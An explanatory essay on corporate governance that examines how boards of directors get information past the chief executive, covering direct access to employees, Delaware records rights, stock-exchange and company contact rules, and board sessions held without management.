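# Directors' direct access to employees below the chief executive

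## How a board learns what happens inside a company

Directors have direct access to employees when they can hear from them without the chief executive choosing who speaks, relaying what is said or attending. This matters because, at most companies, the board oversees the chief executive but gets most of its information about the company from him or her.

A board of directors is a group of perhaps ten people who hold final legal authority over a company. Shareholders, if there are any, elect the directors; in a charity, the sitting directors usually choose their own successors. The directors appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay and can vote to dismiss them, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. They also approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or the annual budget, and leave the rest to the chief executive, who hires the senior managers and runs the business day to day.

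Boards seldom dismiss a chief executive, and directors do not seem to see themselves mainly as a check on one. Directors told Scott Graffin, a professor of management at the University of Georgia, and his co-authors that their job was to pick the best chief executive they could find, then advise and support that person. Graffin said directors want a well-run company, "but they don't want to run it".

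The chief executive usually sits on the board, sometimes along with another senior employee, and these members are called executive directors. In a listed American company, most of the other members are independent directors, who neither work for the company nor have ties to it that could sway their judgement. Many of them used to be chief executives elsewhere, though The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that boards were adding people who know technology, cybersecurity or staff management. One director chairs the meetings. If the chief executive is the chair, the independent directors commonly choose one of themselves, the lead independent director, to speak for them.

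Independent directors know less about a company than insiders do, a drawback that the legal scholar Nicola Sharpe described in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (2013). Independent directors have other jobs. According to a survey that Sharpe cites, the boards of large American companies met in person an average of eight times in 2007, and directors spent about sixteen hours a month on board work, including reading and travel. The job is still part-time, though those figures are now old.

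Sharpe sorts the resulting problems into access, accuracy and assimilation. Access is unequal because a chief executive can request information from anywhere in the company at any time, while the board has to wait for what it is sent, and many managers do not show directors the performance measures they use themselves. Accuracy suffers even when the chief executive is honest, because people committed to a plan tend to notice and pass on the evidence that favours it. Some also have a loss to hide. Assimilation, or taking in the information, is hard when the papers are late, long and badly organised. In 2001 the directors of the conglomerate Tyco knew that the company was lending money to its executives, but they did not look into the terms or check whether the chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, had repaid his loans.

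Even knowledge gained from long experience at a company goes out of date quickly. Howard Schultz stepped down as chief executive of Starbucks in 2000 and stayed on as chairman. He later admitted that as chairman he had missed the company's strategic mistakes and should have known more.

Reformers have often responded by appointing someone other than the chief executive as chair. Sharpe reports that several studies found little or no link between a separate chair and company performance, and she explains this by saying that a new chair doesn't change the flow of information. Those studies don't prove her explanation, because company performance is only a rough measure of what directors know. But following a single piece of bad news upward shows why a new chair might make little difference.

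### From the test bench to the board papers

Take an invented case. An engineer at a vehicle maker tests a new brake controller forty times, and it fails three times.

An engineer who sees brakes fail in testing first decides whether there is anything to report. She can spend a fortnight repeating the trials before she tells anybody, blame the test rig, or discard three odd readings as outliers. None of this need be dishonest, since test rigs do go wrong. If she reports the result in full, her team leader writes it up for the programme manager, who mostly wants to know whether the launch date holds, and changes "three failures in forty" to "some anomalies, under investigation". The programme manager has to fit a dozen such notes on one page, with a coloured status for each component. He can mark the brakes amber, hold the item over until next month, or mark it green because the team has promised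 a fix.

The page goes to the head of engineering, who reports directly to the chief executive. It shows one amber square, for the brakes, among the green ones. She knows that the chief executive has announced the launch date to investors. Neither she nor anyone else at the weekly meeting has seen the brake trials. She can raise the problem there, mention it in passing, or wait for the fix.

The chief executive then decides what the directors will read. He or she can defend leaving the brakes out, because boards are not supposed to deal with components. The chief executive can also mention them in a line in an appendix, or give them ten minutes on the agenda with the reassuring explanation first. Lawyers may tone down the wording for fear of how it would read in a lawsuit. At the meeting, the chair can let an earlier item overrun, and a director who got the papers two nights before may never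 have reached the appendix.

If a worrying result must pass through five people, from the engineer to the chief executive, and each passes it on nine times in ten, the board has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of hearing about it. About two in five such results never reach the board, even though everyone involved is fairly conscientious. If each person also takes two weeks, the result takes ten weeks to arrive, which is longer than the six or seven weeks between meetings of a board that meets eight times a year. People may also soften the result as they summarise it. This is harder for a director to detect than loss or delay, because every summary may be true.

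The example also shows that what a director learns depends heavily on whom they talk to. A director who speaks privately with the head of engineering bypasses the chief executive, but cannot learn from that conversation what the programme manager left out of the written report.

### What counts as direct access

A director's contact with an employee is direct if the chief executive neither sits in on it nor chooses the employee. Directors do not have direct access to the head of finance when she presents the accounts to the board with the chief executive in the room, or to the employees they meet on a factory tour if the chief executive picked them. A director who telephones a plant manager does have direct access, even if the director tells the chief executive about the call afterwards, a courtesy that Sharpe recommends.

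She proposes a few ways for boards to get information that the chief executive has not filtered. One is open access to staff, including lower and middle managers. Another is an ombudsperson, an employee who hears colleagues' concerns and reports them to the board. Many companies already have an ombudsperson for compliance, but that person often reports to the chief executive, which defeats the purpose. She would also let directors see sales reports, customer complaints and budgets. Reading records is not direct access to employees, but reading the complaints can help a director decide whom to call.

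Direct access lets directors get information from employees, but not give them orders. A director may ask an engineer what happened in a set of trials, but if he tells her to run more, he is managing the company rather than overseeing it, and she has two bosses. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because she may take even a question as an instruction and drop her other work to answer it. Chief executives worry about this. In a 2001 survey of 132 of them, which Sharpe cites, almost half of the North Americans did not agree that directors should be able to reach employees and facilities outside the boardroom, and another quarter were unsure. Many companies have a contact policy, a written or unwritten rule on when and how directors may speak to staff.

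An employee who blows the whistle on a safety problem to a regulator or a newspaper bypasses the board, and the directors may be the last to learn of it. American law protects people who report suspected wrongdoing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Sharpe argues that such formal routes work less well than informal ones open to directors, but she relies on an earlier law article rather than a comparison of results, so her claim is best read as a reasonable guess. The two routes also serve different purposes, because a regulator can act when the board itself is at fault and a director can step in while a problem is still small.

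### How many directors see a problem

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, asked its members about barriers to a good relationship between the board and the chief executive. In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 38 per cent of the 146 directors who answered named ineffective information flow between the two as one of the biggest. This was the most common answer, but only by a small margin. The percentages work out at 56 directors for information flow, 55 for the board's failure to make its expectations clear and 53 for conflicting priorities.

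The same survey, of 201 public company directors in the spring of 2025, gives little sign of conflict between boards and chief executives. *Public Company Directors Speak!* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of those who rated the relationship between board and chief executive called it excellent. Many directors also think information moves badly, though the published percentages do not show how far the two groups overlap. The share reporting poor information flow includes only directors who have noticed that something is missing. A director whose chief executive filters information skilfully would have no reason to report a problem.

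### The model of friendly boards

A sensible chief executive may not tell the board everything, even though directors are there partly to help. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, explains why, using a model in which three parties move in turn.

The shareholders, who want the company to be worth as much as possible, first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then decides whether to share information about the company's possible projects that the board doesn't have. The chief executive also wants the company to do well, but likes being in control and prefers a project that is sometimes not the best one for shareholders. Finally, the board decides how hard to monitor, which takes effort. If monitoring succeeds, the board takes over the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive decides, with whatever advice the board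 can offer.

When the chief executive shares information, the board gives better advice, which the chief executive welcomes. The board also has more reason to monitor, because directors who understand the company's projects can choose better among them if they take over the decision. An independent board monitors even more, since its aims are closer to the shareholders'. Beyond some level of independence, the chief executive does better to withhold information, and the board then knows too little to advise or evaluate. Shareholders may therefore be better off with a friendlier, less independent board. This problem arises because the same directors both advise and evaluate the chief executive, which is why Adams and Ferreira went on to compare single boards with systems, like Germany's, that have a separate supervisory board.

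A stripped-down version of the chief executive's choice fits on one line. Let *A* be what good advice is worth to the chief executive, and *L* the cost to him or her of having the board take over the decision. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a takeover if the chief executive stays silent, and *p*₁ the chance if he or she speaks. The chief executive speaks when

*A* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *A* set to 10 and *L* to 40. Its last two rows extend the reasoning to a board that also hears from employees, who are not in the original model.

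| Board | *p*₀ (silent) | *p*₁ (speaks) | Expected cost of speaking | Chief executive's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 | Speaks |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.6 | 16 | Stays silent |
| Strict, with its own sources | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8 | Speaks |
| Strict, with its own sources, and more suspicious | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16 | Stays silent |

Other sources help in the third row because silence no longer protects the chief executive. If the directors will probably hear about the brakes from an engineer, the chief executive does better to tell them first and get their advice. In the last row, the chief executive sees the directors' calls to staff as the start of a case for dismissal, expects the directors to use anything he or she says, and starts withholding information again. Which row a real company is in depends a good deal on how the directors approach staff. Routine contact that began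 long before anybody had doubts should look less like an investigation than a sudden round of telephone calls does.

The effect of direct access also depends on what employees know. Engineers can tell a director about a failed brake test, so a chief executive gains little by hiding one. But they cannot report the chief executive's private conversation with a possible buyer of the company, so the board still relies on what the chief executive chooses to share about such matters. A board that has strained its relationship with the chief executive by going to the engineers may hear less about a sale.

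Evidence for the model is suggestive at best. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, based on a large survey Adams ran later, compared directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors with those whose chief executive often asked them for advice. The monitors felt that they took less part in boardroom discussion. This could be because chief executives confide less in stricter directors, but it fits equally well with a chief executive who never confided in anyone, leaving the directors nothing to do but monitor. Taking part in discussion is also only a rough measure of how much the chief executive tells directors.

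### Boeing

The court case over Boeing, the American aircraft maker, concerned directors who had no regular means of learning what was happening inside the company. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies incorporated in that state. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to the company's central risks, and to act on the warnings it produces. Lawsuits claiming that directors failed to do this rarely succeed.

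In September 2021 the court let the shareholders' main claims against Boeing's directors go ahead. At that stage a judge takes a complaint's well-pleaded allegations as true, so the opinion describes what the shareholders could plausibly allege, largely from company records, rather than facts established at trial. In their account, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and management had no set duty to report on it. Boeing also had no internal system through which employees could bring safety concerns to the board. Employees had complained to managers, but the warnings management received did not reach the board.

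In terms of the brake example, the news stopped one step below the directors and had no other way to reach them. But a complaints channel would have addressed only part of what the court described. According to a summary of the ruling on JD Supra, a legal news site, the shareholders alleged both that the board had failed "to establish a reporting system for airplane safety" and that it had turned "a blind eye to a red flag". The red flag was the first crash, which the directors knew about as soon as everyone else did. The court concluded that a majority of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and the case settled for $237.5 million without a trial.

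## Directors' right to question staff and the rules that restrict it

The case against Boeing's directors was about a duty that directors owe together, which is a separate matter from whether a single director may question an engineer. Delaware law gives each director a strong right to see the company's records, but a much weaker claim to its employees' time. Companies mostly decide the rest themselves, partly in published guidelines and partly through unwritten habits.

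### The right to see records

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. Shareholders have a narrower right. A director with a proper purpose has "virtually unfettered access", according to *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019), an article from the legal publisher ALM. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

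*Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), a ruling by one of that court's judges, dealt with a board that had shut out one of its members. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest shareholder, OTK Associates. In March 2013 OTK announced it would nominate seven candidates for the eight board seats. Kalisman alleged that the other directors then secretly resumed work on a plan to restructure the company's finances. When he asked, the company's lawyer told him no transaction was under consideration.

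On Friday 29 March, Kalisman received notice of two meetings the next day, along with 462 pages of documents. Morgans was to hand over the Delano Hotel in Miami Beach and a subsidiary to investors controlled by another director, Ronald Burkle. In return, the investors would give up shares, warrants and debt they held in Morgans. On Saturday, a committee that included Kalisman voted to form a subcommittee without him, and later that afternoon the other directors approved the deal.

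Kalisman sued for the documents behind the deal, including the lawyers' advice. The company claimed attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer confidential. Laster mostly sided with Kalisman. Quoting earlier decisions, he described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered" and wrote that a company cannot choose which directors receive which information. The directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so a majority cannot normally keep the lawyers' advice from one of them.

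Laster listed three limits on a director's access to legal advice. Directors can agree in advance to a narrower right, though Laster did not decide how narrow it could be. A board can openly appoint a committee with its own lawyers, who may keep their advice within the committee while it does its work. And a board can withhold advice once it and a director are so clearly opposed that he can no longer reasonably regard the board's lawyers as his own. At Morgans that point came only on 30 March, because until then the other directors had concealed what they were doing.

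The other directors also argued that Kalisman would use the information to harm the company. Laster answered that the law presumes directors act in good faith, and that the company can sue one who doesn't. Concrete evidence of misuse might have changed the result. Laster cites an earlier case in which the court found a director's purpose improper. That director was seeking information for a shareholder who wanted to sell its shares and had promised him a percentage of the price. In 2016 the court limited what a director of Suburban Waste Services could inspect, because he meant to use the records to compete with the company or harm it. *Court of Chancery Denies Director Full Inspection Rights*, a note by the Delaware law firm Morris James, called that decision "almost unprecedented".

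A director can keep this right even while in open conflict with the company. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, sued as a shareholder while still a director and also asked to inspect records. According to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation*, the court held that the lawsuit was no reason to reject his request. It also held that a director should not have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get records, since directors already owe the company a duty to keep them confidential.

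### From records to conversations

All of these disputes were about documents. Section 220(d) covers existing books and records. It does not oblige an employee to answer a director's questions, even if her account of a brake test, for example, was never written down.

A director could try to argue that the right to see company documents extends to questioning employees. Laster wrote of a right to information, which he tied to the director's duty to protect the company, and what an engineer remembers is information. An argument from equal treatment may be stronger, because the company would struggle to justify forbidding one director to telephone the head of engineering if the chair of the board can do so whenever he likes. However, both arguments rely on rulings about documents, and a director who won would gain only a meeting, since no judge can order an employee to be candid.

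A united board has little need for such arguments, because it can tell the chief executive to make employees available and dismiss a chief executive who refuses. The gap in the law matters to a director in the minority, as Kalisman was, or to one with an early doubt that she cannot yet justify to her colleagues.

The everyday messages in which bad news first appears are the hardest records for directors to get. Morris James points out that section 220 gives directors less than the parties to an ordinary lawsuit can demand from each other. In a 2016 case about the company NavLink, the court explained which communications count as company records. From that case, Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes that directors should ask for what they really need and avoid requesting "all communications" when that might include routine daily exchanges.

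That advice helps only a director who already knows what to look for. A director who hasn't heard about the brake trials has no reason to ask for the test log, and a request for every message in the engineering department would probably fail. He would learn which document he needs by talking to the engineer for ten minutes.

Conversation can also be faster than litigation. Laster ruled 18 days after the Morgans board voted. The papers Kalisman received the day before the vote included a certificate from the company's chief financial officer, so at least one senior employee probably knew of the deal before he did. A director used to calling the finance chief might have heard about it in time. But the finance chief might equally have kept quiet, as the company's lawyer had, even if the director had a right to ask.

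### The stock exchange rule

Since 2003, the New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to adopt and publish governance guidelines, which state how the board intends to work. The guidelines must cover seven topics, including directors' access to management. In *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the legal scholar Jennifer O'Hare traces the requirement to the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001. Enron's board had met only five times a year, for an hour or two each time, and critics faulted its directors for failing to understand the business. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked the exchanges to review their standards, and a committee of the New York exchange reported in June 2002.

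The committee proposed firm rules on some matters, such as requiring that most directors be independent and that directors meet regularly without management. On access, it asked only that companies disclose a policy, and it left the content to each board. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that directors need the chief executive's consent before calling employees, without explaining why.

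Several experts who sent the committee comments, including the NACD, had wanted a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company either follows a recommended practice or explains publicly why it doesn't. The committee gave no reason for choosing the weaker approach. O'Hare suspects the exchange feared losing companies to competitors such as Nasdaq, which does not require guidelines.

O'Hare read the guidelines of fifty of the largest American companies and found that nearly all of them promised the board access to management, with Amazon's the exception. Most left it unclear whether the board had to follow its own guidelines, and companies did not have to report departures from them. An access clause is therefore weak evidence of what directors do. A chief executive who is known to resent directors' calls to staff can make the clause useless.

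### General Motors' wording and its descendants

Much of the usual language comes from General Motors, whose board issued 28 guidelines in January 1994. An adviser to the board recalls in *Present at the Creation* that such documents "pretty much didn't exist" at the time. In *At GM, a Magna Carta for Directors*, the journalist Judith Dobrzynski highlighted the promise that directors would have "complete access to GM's management".

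The promise was conditional on directors using judgement so that their contacts did not distract the business, and copying any written contact to the chief executive and the chairman. The full clause appears in Lipton (1994), *Board of Directors Guidelines on Corporate Governance Issues*, where Martin Lipton, a New York corporate lawyer, set General Motors' text beside a model for other large companies. He also gave boards a reason to adopt similar principles: in a speech the day before, the chief justice of Delaware had left the impression that judges reviewing a board's decisions would consider whether it had them.

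Lipton's access clause repeats General Motors' almost word for word, but has directors copy only the chairman on their messages to staff. He wrote it for companies whose chairman is also the chief executive, so the only person sure to receive a copy is the one the director may be asking about. General Motors' chairman at the time was not an executive, so someone other than the chief executive also saw what directors wrote to staff and could notice if an employee later suffered for her reply.

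Both texts also encourage management to bring managers who know the subject or have a future at the company into board meetings. These visits benefit directors but are not direct access, because the chief executive's team picks the visitors.

In its December 2025 guidelines, General Motors (2025) still promises directors complete access and asks them to send copies of their written communications, now to "the Chair or CEO, as appropriate". If one person holds both posts, that person receives the copies either way. The guidelines do not list the lead independent director as a recipient.

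The large technology companies have loosened the wording. The *Corporate Governance Guidelines* of Alphabet, Google's parent company (last revised in January 2026), give directors access to "management and employees as needed to fulfill their duties" and do not require them to copy anyone on their messages. The next sentence, about bringing managers into meetings, still uses General Motors' wording from 1994. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (February 2025) encourage directors to speak directly to any member of management about their questions or concerns, and also have no copying rule.

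Alphabet's clause covers employees further down the company than Meta's does, so only an Alphabet director can cite a clause when asking to talk to an ordinary engineer. That director may still have to argue about what "as needed" means, and Alphabet's guidelines are, by their own description, a flexible framework without binding legal force. Meta's clause encourages contact, which makes a call look normal, while a bare right can make it look like an accusation.

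Both companies control what directors say to outsiders more closely than what they ask employees. Meta's directors need approval from its communications team before they talk to the press about the company. Alphabet expects directors to coordinate with management before they meet outside groups that have dealings with the company.

The NACD's own governance guidelines give its board "complete and open access" to senior managers and staff at all times. They also require directors to report matters of substance to the chief executive and to copy him or her on any written message about those matters to other employees. An employee who takes a director's call therefore knows beforehand that the chief executive will probably hear what it was about.

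### Bahrain's two routes

Bahrain's central bank has written an access clause for the firms it supervises. *Directors' Communication with Management* (2019), part of the bank's rulebook, says that non-executive directors should have "free access" to management outside board meetings, and that this access should go through the chief executive or the chairman of the audit committee. *Directors' Communication with Management* (2011) contains almost the same clause for insurance consultants, insurance managers and a few other insurance businesses.

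A director who goes through the audit committee chairman can reach a manager without the chief executive knowing. Going through the chief executive reveals the question before the manager hears it, and the chief executive may suggest that someone else is better placed to answer. The clause allows either route, but where everybody normally goes through the chief executive, people at the firm will notice when a director doesn't. The audit committee route therefore protects an inquiry best if directors also use it for routine questions.

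The table compares the clauses. Its last column covers only what the chief executive learns because of the rule, though he or she may also hear about a conversation in other ways.

| Guidelines | Whom directors may approach | What the chief executive learns |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1994 | Management | The text of any written contact |
| Lipton's model, 1994 | Management | The text of any written contact, as chairman |
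| General Motors, 2025 | Management | The text of written contact, unless it goes only to a separate chair |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Management and employees | Nothing |
| Meta, February 2025 | Any member of management | Nothing |
| NACD | Senior managers and staff | Matters of substance, and written messages about them |
| Bahrain | Management | The request, if the director uses that route |

### What each restriction gives away

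Suppose a director wants to ask the engineer from the brake tests whether the controller is safe. Under a contact policy, the company can ask the director, from the weakest restriction to the strongest, to copy the chief executive on messages, give notice of the conversation, send the request through an officer, accept a chaperone, or obtain permission.

If a director writes to an employee with a copy to the chief executive, the chief executive learns what the director is asking and what he suspects. The employee sees that the chief executive is copied and writes an answer that suits both readers. General Motors' rule doesn't cover telephone calls, so a director with a delicate question will call instead. He then gets a franker answer but no written record of it, which will matter if he has to persuade other directors later.

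From a director's notice, the chief executive learns that a conversation will happen, and usually with whom. The timing of the notice matters more than its wording. A chief executive who hears on Monday about a call on Thursday has three days to speak to the engineer first, perhaps only to make sure that she has the latest figures. Notice after the call gives no such chance. How much the chief executive learns also depends on the director's habits. If only three people ran the brake trials, notice of a "conversation with engineering about brakes" nearly identifies the engineer without naming her, but the chief executive learns very little from the same notice if the director talks to twenty engineers a year on all sorts of subjects.

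Sending requests through an officer, such as the company's top lawyer, causes delay and lets the officer substitute one employee for another. Without refusing the request, the officer may suggest the head of engineering because she has a complete overview, and the director then hears from the person whose summary he wanted to check. Most such officers work for the chief executive, so the director should assume that the chief executive will learn of the request. The audit committee chairman, who is the intermediary in Bahrain, is a better choice because he is a director himself.

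The chief executive can learn the most when a manager or lawyer sits in, because that person can report what the engineer said, what she avoided and where she hesitated. The company may have a good reason to require a chaperone, for instance when the engineer is a likely witness in a lawsuit and a careless remark could do damage. But if the chaperone answers to the chief executive, the contact is hardly direct, because it is close to having the chief executive in the room, and the engineer will probably keep to what is already in the written report.

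Requiring the chief executive's permission is the strongest restriction, because it lets the chief executive stop the conversation altogether. But it can reveal less to the chief executive than a chaperone would, because once permission is given, the director and the engineer may talk alone. The engineer will still know that the chief executive approved of her as a source, and may wonder why. If the chief executive refuses, the director can take the refusal to the board and ask for the reason. A chief executive who wants to prevent a conversation therefore does better to postpone it until after the launch, when everyone is less busy and the answer matters less.

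None of the company guidelines above requires advance notice, a chaperone or permission. O'Hare found that nearly all the largest companies promise access, which suggests that any stricter limits are in internal instructions or in directors' sense of good manners. There is some reason to think such limits exist, since only a minority of the North American chief executives in the 2001 survey that Sharpe cites supported directors' contact with staff.

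An unwritten limit can be harder on employees than a written one. If a published policy allows directors to call an engineer and allows her to answer, she can show it to her boss. If she knows only that the chief executive dislikes such calls, she has to guess how likely retaliation is, and it is safer for her to say little.

### The case for limits

Chief executives have legitimate reasons to want some control over directors' contacts with employees. The most familiar is that an employee may take a director's question as an order, which can conflict with instructions from management. If an engineer runs more brake trials after a director's call and the launch slips by a month, the chief executive can fairly tell the board that one of its members caused the delay. A board that wants to hold the chief executive responsible for results has to leave him or her in charge of the work.

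This is a strong argument against giving instructions but a weaker one against asking questions, because a board can reduce the confusion by telling both directors and employees what a director's call means. Under Bahrain's clause, *Directors' Communication with Management*, the board should make its policy known to managers to ease any worry about the director's authority. A director can also open each call by saying that he is there to learn and that the engineer should change nothing on his account. Some employees will still read a question as a hint. Boards can respond by training directors to ask neutral questions, and perhaps by keeping those who do it worst from questioning engineers, but sending a copy to the chief executive would not make a loaded question more neutral.

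One complaint about directors' questioning itself is that it overloads management. Randall Peterson, a professor at London Business School, makes it in *Why chairs must act to broker board-CEO relations* (2026), published by the Swiss business school IMD. He writes that boards now want earlier warnings, more scenarios and more frequent updates, partly because the world has become less predictable and partly because regulators and customers watch boards more closely. Boards have also become more varied. A former finance chief and a former head of personnel want different evidence about the same decision, and management has to supply both. Peterson warns that these requests can take over executives' time and eventually lead to bad decisions and burnout.

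He bases this on long experience of interviewing and working with directors and executives, and gives no figures for the hours involved. A rough calculation shows when the worry is serious. Suppose that nine independent directors each call two employees a month, and that each call takes three hours of the employee's time, including preparation. The calls would take 54 hours a month in total. Nobody would notice those hours if they were spread across a large engineering department, but if all 18 calls went to the head of engineering, she would lose about a third of her working month.

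The sensible response is for somebody to coordinate the calls, either limiting their number or sharing them out. IMD describes chairs who do this by persuasion, because a chair has no authority to refuse another director's request for information. One asked directors who wanted something from the chief executive to suggest where he could recover the time. They did not always have a suggestion, but the question made some of them think about how much time they were asking for. Overload does not justify chaperones, because they would add another 18 hours a month if each of those calls lasted an hour.

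Some of Peterson's advice even supports more contact with staff. Most of the strain he describes falls on the chief executive, and directors who talk to other executives relieve some of it. In one of his examples, Sarah, the board chair of an American electronics retailer, worked with her chief executive to introduce a newly hired e-commerce executive to a director with long experience in that field. The two then talked regularly, especially before the board had to approve an e-commerce project.

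The chief executive helped to choose that executive, so the first meetings were not fully direct access, though the later ones may have been. This hardly matters when the meetings are for advice on running a web shop, but it would matter if the directors began to wonder whether the chief executive was exaggerating online sales, because the e-commerce executive would owe him both the job and the introduction. Peterson wants chairs to arrange such contacts in close partnership with the chief executive, and he is writing about boards that trust their chief executive.

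An old worry about hierarchies is that a chief executive may avoid hiring strong deputies if they can show the board how good they are, because one of them could replace him. In an invented example, a strong deputy improves the chief executive's results by an amount worth 10 to him, and he values keeping his job at 80. If the deputy talks freely with directors, the chance that they replace the chief executive rises by 15 percentage points. His expected loss is 12, which exceeds the gain of 10, so he hires somebody weaker. If he controls the contact, the chance rises by only 5 points and the expected loss is 4, so he hires the strong deputy.

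Unlike the problem of mixed instructions, this one arises even if directors only listen. But it applies only to the few people who could plausibly take over as chief executive, and boards need to know those people to plan for a succession. Since 1994, General Motors' guidelines have encouraged management to introduce them to the board. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a director who knows the staff might notice that the chief executive keeps hiring weak deputies. A test engineer several levels down is no threat to any top executive's job, so this problem is no reason to restrict directors' calls to her.

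The chief executive also deserves a fair chance to answer before the board acts on what the engineer told the director. A director who has heard only from the engineer may mistake three failures in forty for a scandal, when the head of engineering knows that the team found a faulty sensor the next day. This is a reason to tell the chief executive before the board decides, which may be weeks after the conversation, and the director can usually raise the substance without naming the engineer.

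Together, these arguments justify a firm ban on directors giving orders to staff, some control over the number of calls, and a hearing for the chief executive before the board acts, but not a requirement to tell him about every conversation in advance. For routine questions, a note afterwards takes little effort and keeps relations friendly. When the question is about the chief executive, the director needs somebody else to tell, such as the chair or the head of the audit committee. If the chief executive is also the chair, that person has to be another independent director, a case that Lipton's model clause left out.

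## Board meetings held without management

A director who has doubts about the chief executive can raise them with the other independent directors in an executive session, which is all or part of a board meeting held without management. The name is confusing because executives don't attend. "Executive" here refers to making decisions, according to the NACD's *Executive Sessions* (2024).

### How the sessions became compulsory

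Some reformers wanted to give directors much more than private meetings. In 1982 the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and law professors, proposed that the independent directors of large companies should be able to hire their own lawyers, inspect records and interview employees, which would let them gather information without going through senior executives. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, an opponent of the project, recalls in *A Critique of the NYSE's Director Independence Listing Standards* (2002) that the institute met sharp criticism and turned nearly all of its compulsory rules for boards into recommendations.

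Mandatory rules returned after Enron's collapse. On 1 August 2002 the board of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) approved a proposal to require directors who are not managers to meet regularly without management. The exchange let each company decide how freely its directors could talk to staff.

The exchange received more than 300 letters about its plans. NYSE's *Corporate Governance Rule Proposals* (2002) reports that the great majority of commenters objected to holding sessions without management, to having to name a director to chair them, or to both. They argued that independent committees would provide enough checks, that managers on the board would become second-class directors, and that the other directors would lose management's guidance. They also predicted that compulsory sessions would become mechanical. The exchange kept the sessions but eased the requirement for a chair, explaining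 that companies could rotate the job and did not need a permanent lead director.

The table shows the current rules, as the American law firm Weil summarised them in August 2026 in *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026).

| | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets | Directors who are not managers | Independent directors |
| How often | Regularly, with independent directors meeting alone at least once a year | Regularly, and at least twice a year |
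| Who chairs | A director who is not a manager; the company publishes the name or the method of choosing | No rule |
| Internal audit department | Compulsory | No rule |

The NYSE's yearly minimum applies only to the session for independent directors alone, which a company needs if its other sessions without management include someone who is not independent. The exchange sets no minimum number for those other sessions. Summaries of the rules, including the NACD's, often omit this distinction and give the minimums as one session a year on the NYSE and two on Nasdaq. Both minimums may also be recommendations rather than requirements. Weil writes that Nasdaq sessions "should" take place twice a year, and the NYSE used the same word for its yearly session in 2004, after explaining in 2002 that "should" marked a recommendation.

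Both exchanges require companies with a controlling shareholder to hold the sessions, even though these companies do not need a majority of independent directors. Foreign companies can follow their home country's rules instead. Private companies and charities do not have to hold the sessions, though the NACD reports that many do.

### What happens in a session

Suppose that the board of the vehicle maker with the faulty brake controller consists of the chief executive, the finance chief and nine independent directors. When the ordinary meeting ends, the chief executive and the finance chief leave, along with any managers who came to present. Half of OpenAI's directors in 2023 were employees, so half of its board would have had to leave at this point.

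At a company listed on the NYSE, a director who is a retired executive or the chief executive's sister could attend most board sessions held without management, because neither is a manager now. Neither could attend a session for independent directors. The retailer BJ's says on its investor web page *Board of Directors* that its independent directors meet alone at least twice a year, which is once more than its guidelines require.

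The corporate secretary, the employee who normally takes the minutes, usually leaves too. *Survey Results*, a 2006 poll on TheCorporateCounsel.net, a website for company lawyers, covered who stays for such sessions of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the accounts. In 68 of 79 answers (86 per cent), every employee left the room. Somebody stayed to take minutes in two, and for part of the session in nine.

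If a record of the meeting exists, a director probably wrote it. There is good reason to keep it short, because the chief executive is usually also a director, with a strong right to see company records, and might obtain detailed minutes of what was said about them. But a board with no record will struggle to show later that it discussed a danger, as Boeing's directors found when shareholders searched the company's papers for discussions of airplane safety. A brief note, for example that the directors discussed the brakes and asked for the test results, would deal with both problems.

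An independent chair or lead independent director normally runs the session. Robert Rock writes in *Executive sessions and CEO anxiety* that the head of the nominating committee can run it instead, or the directors can take turns in alphabetical order. He adds that a chief executive who also chairs the board may prefer rotation, because it keeps any one director from building up a rival position.

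The session typically has no set agenda. The NACD lists subjects that suit it, including executives' pay and performance, the choice of the next chief executive, possible mergers and lawsuits. Rock writes that in practice one director's remark can take the discussion to any subject. Directors often discuss the chief executive, and this sometimes turns into an improvised assessment that can differ a good deal from the formal one. At the vehicle maker, one director might ask whether anybody else thought the presentation on the brakes lacked detail, and learn that two others did.

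Neither exchange's rule, as Weil summarises it, covers what the chief executive should be told afterwards. One company's 2025 guidelines make the lead director the main link between the directors who are not managers and the chairman, who may also be the chief executive. At the vehicle maker, the lead director might report that the board would like to see the full brake results next time. The chief executive would learn what the directors want but could not easily tell which of the nine asked for it, whereas a director who telephones the head of engineering alone would not have that anonymity.

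Saying nothing after the meeting is worse, because the chief executive will guess what was said. One chairman and chief executive told Rock that he judged his standing by how long the directors met without him. If they finished in five minutes, he knew he was safe. After fifteen he grew concerned, and after forty-five he was "really nervous".

### Why boards hold them at every meeting

In 2002 the NYSE gave two reasons for regularly scheduling sessions without management. A regular schedule would improve communication among the directors and keep anyone from drawing a "negative inference" when a session was called.

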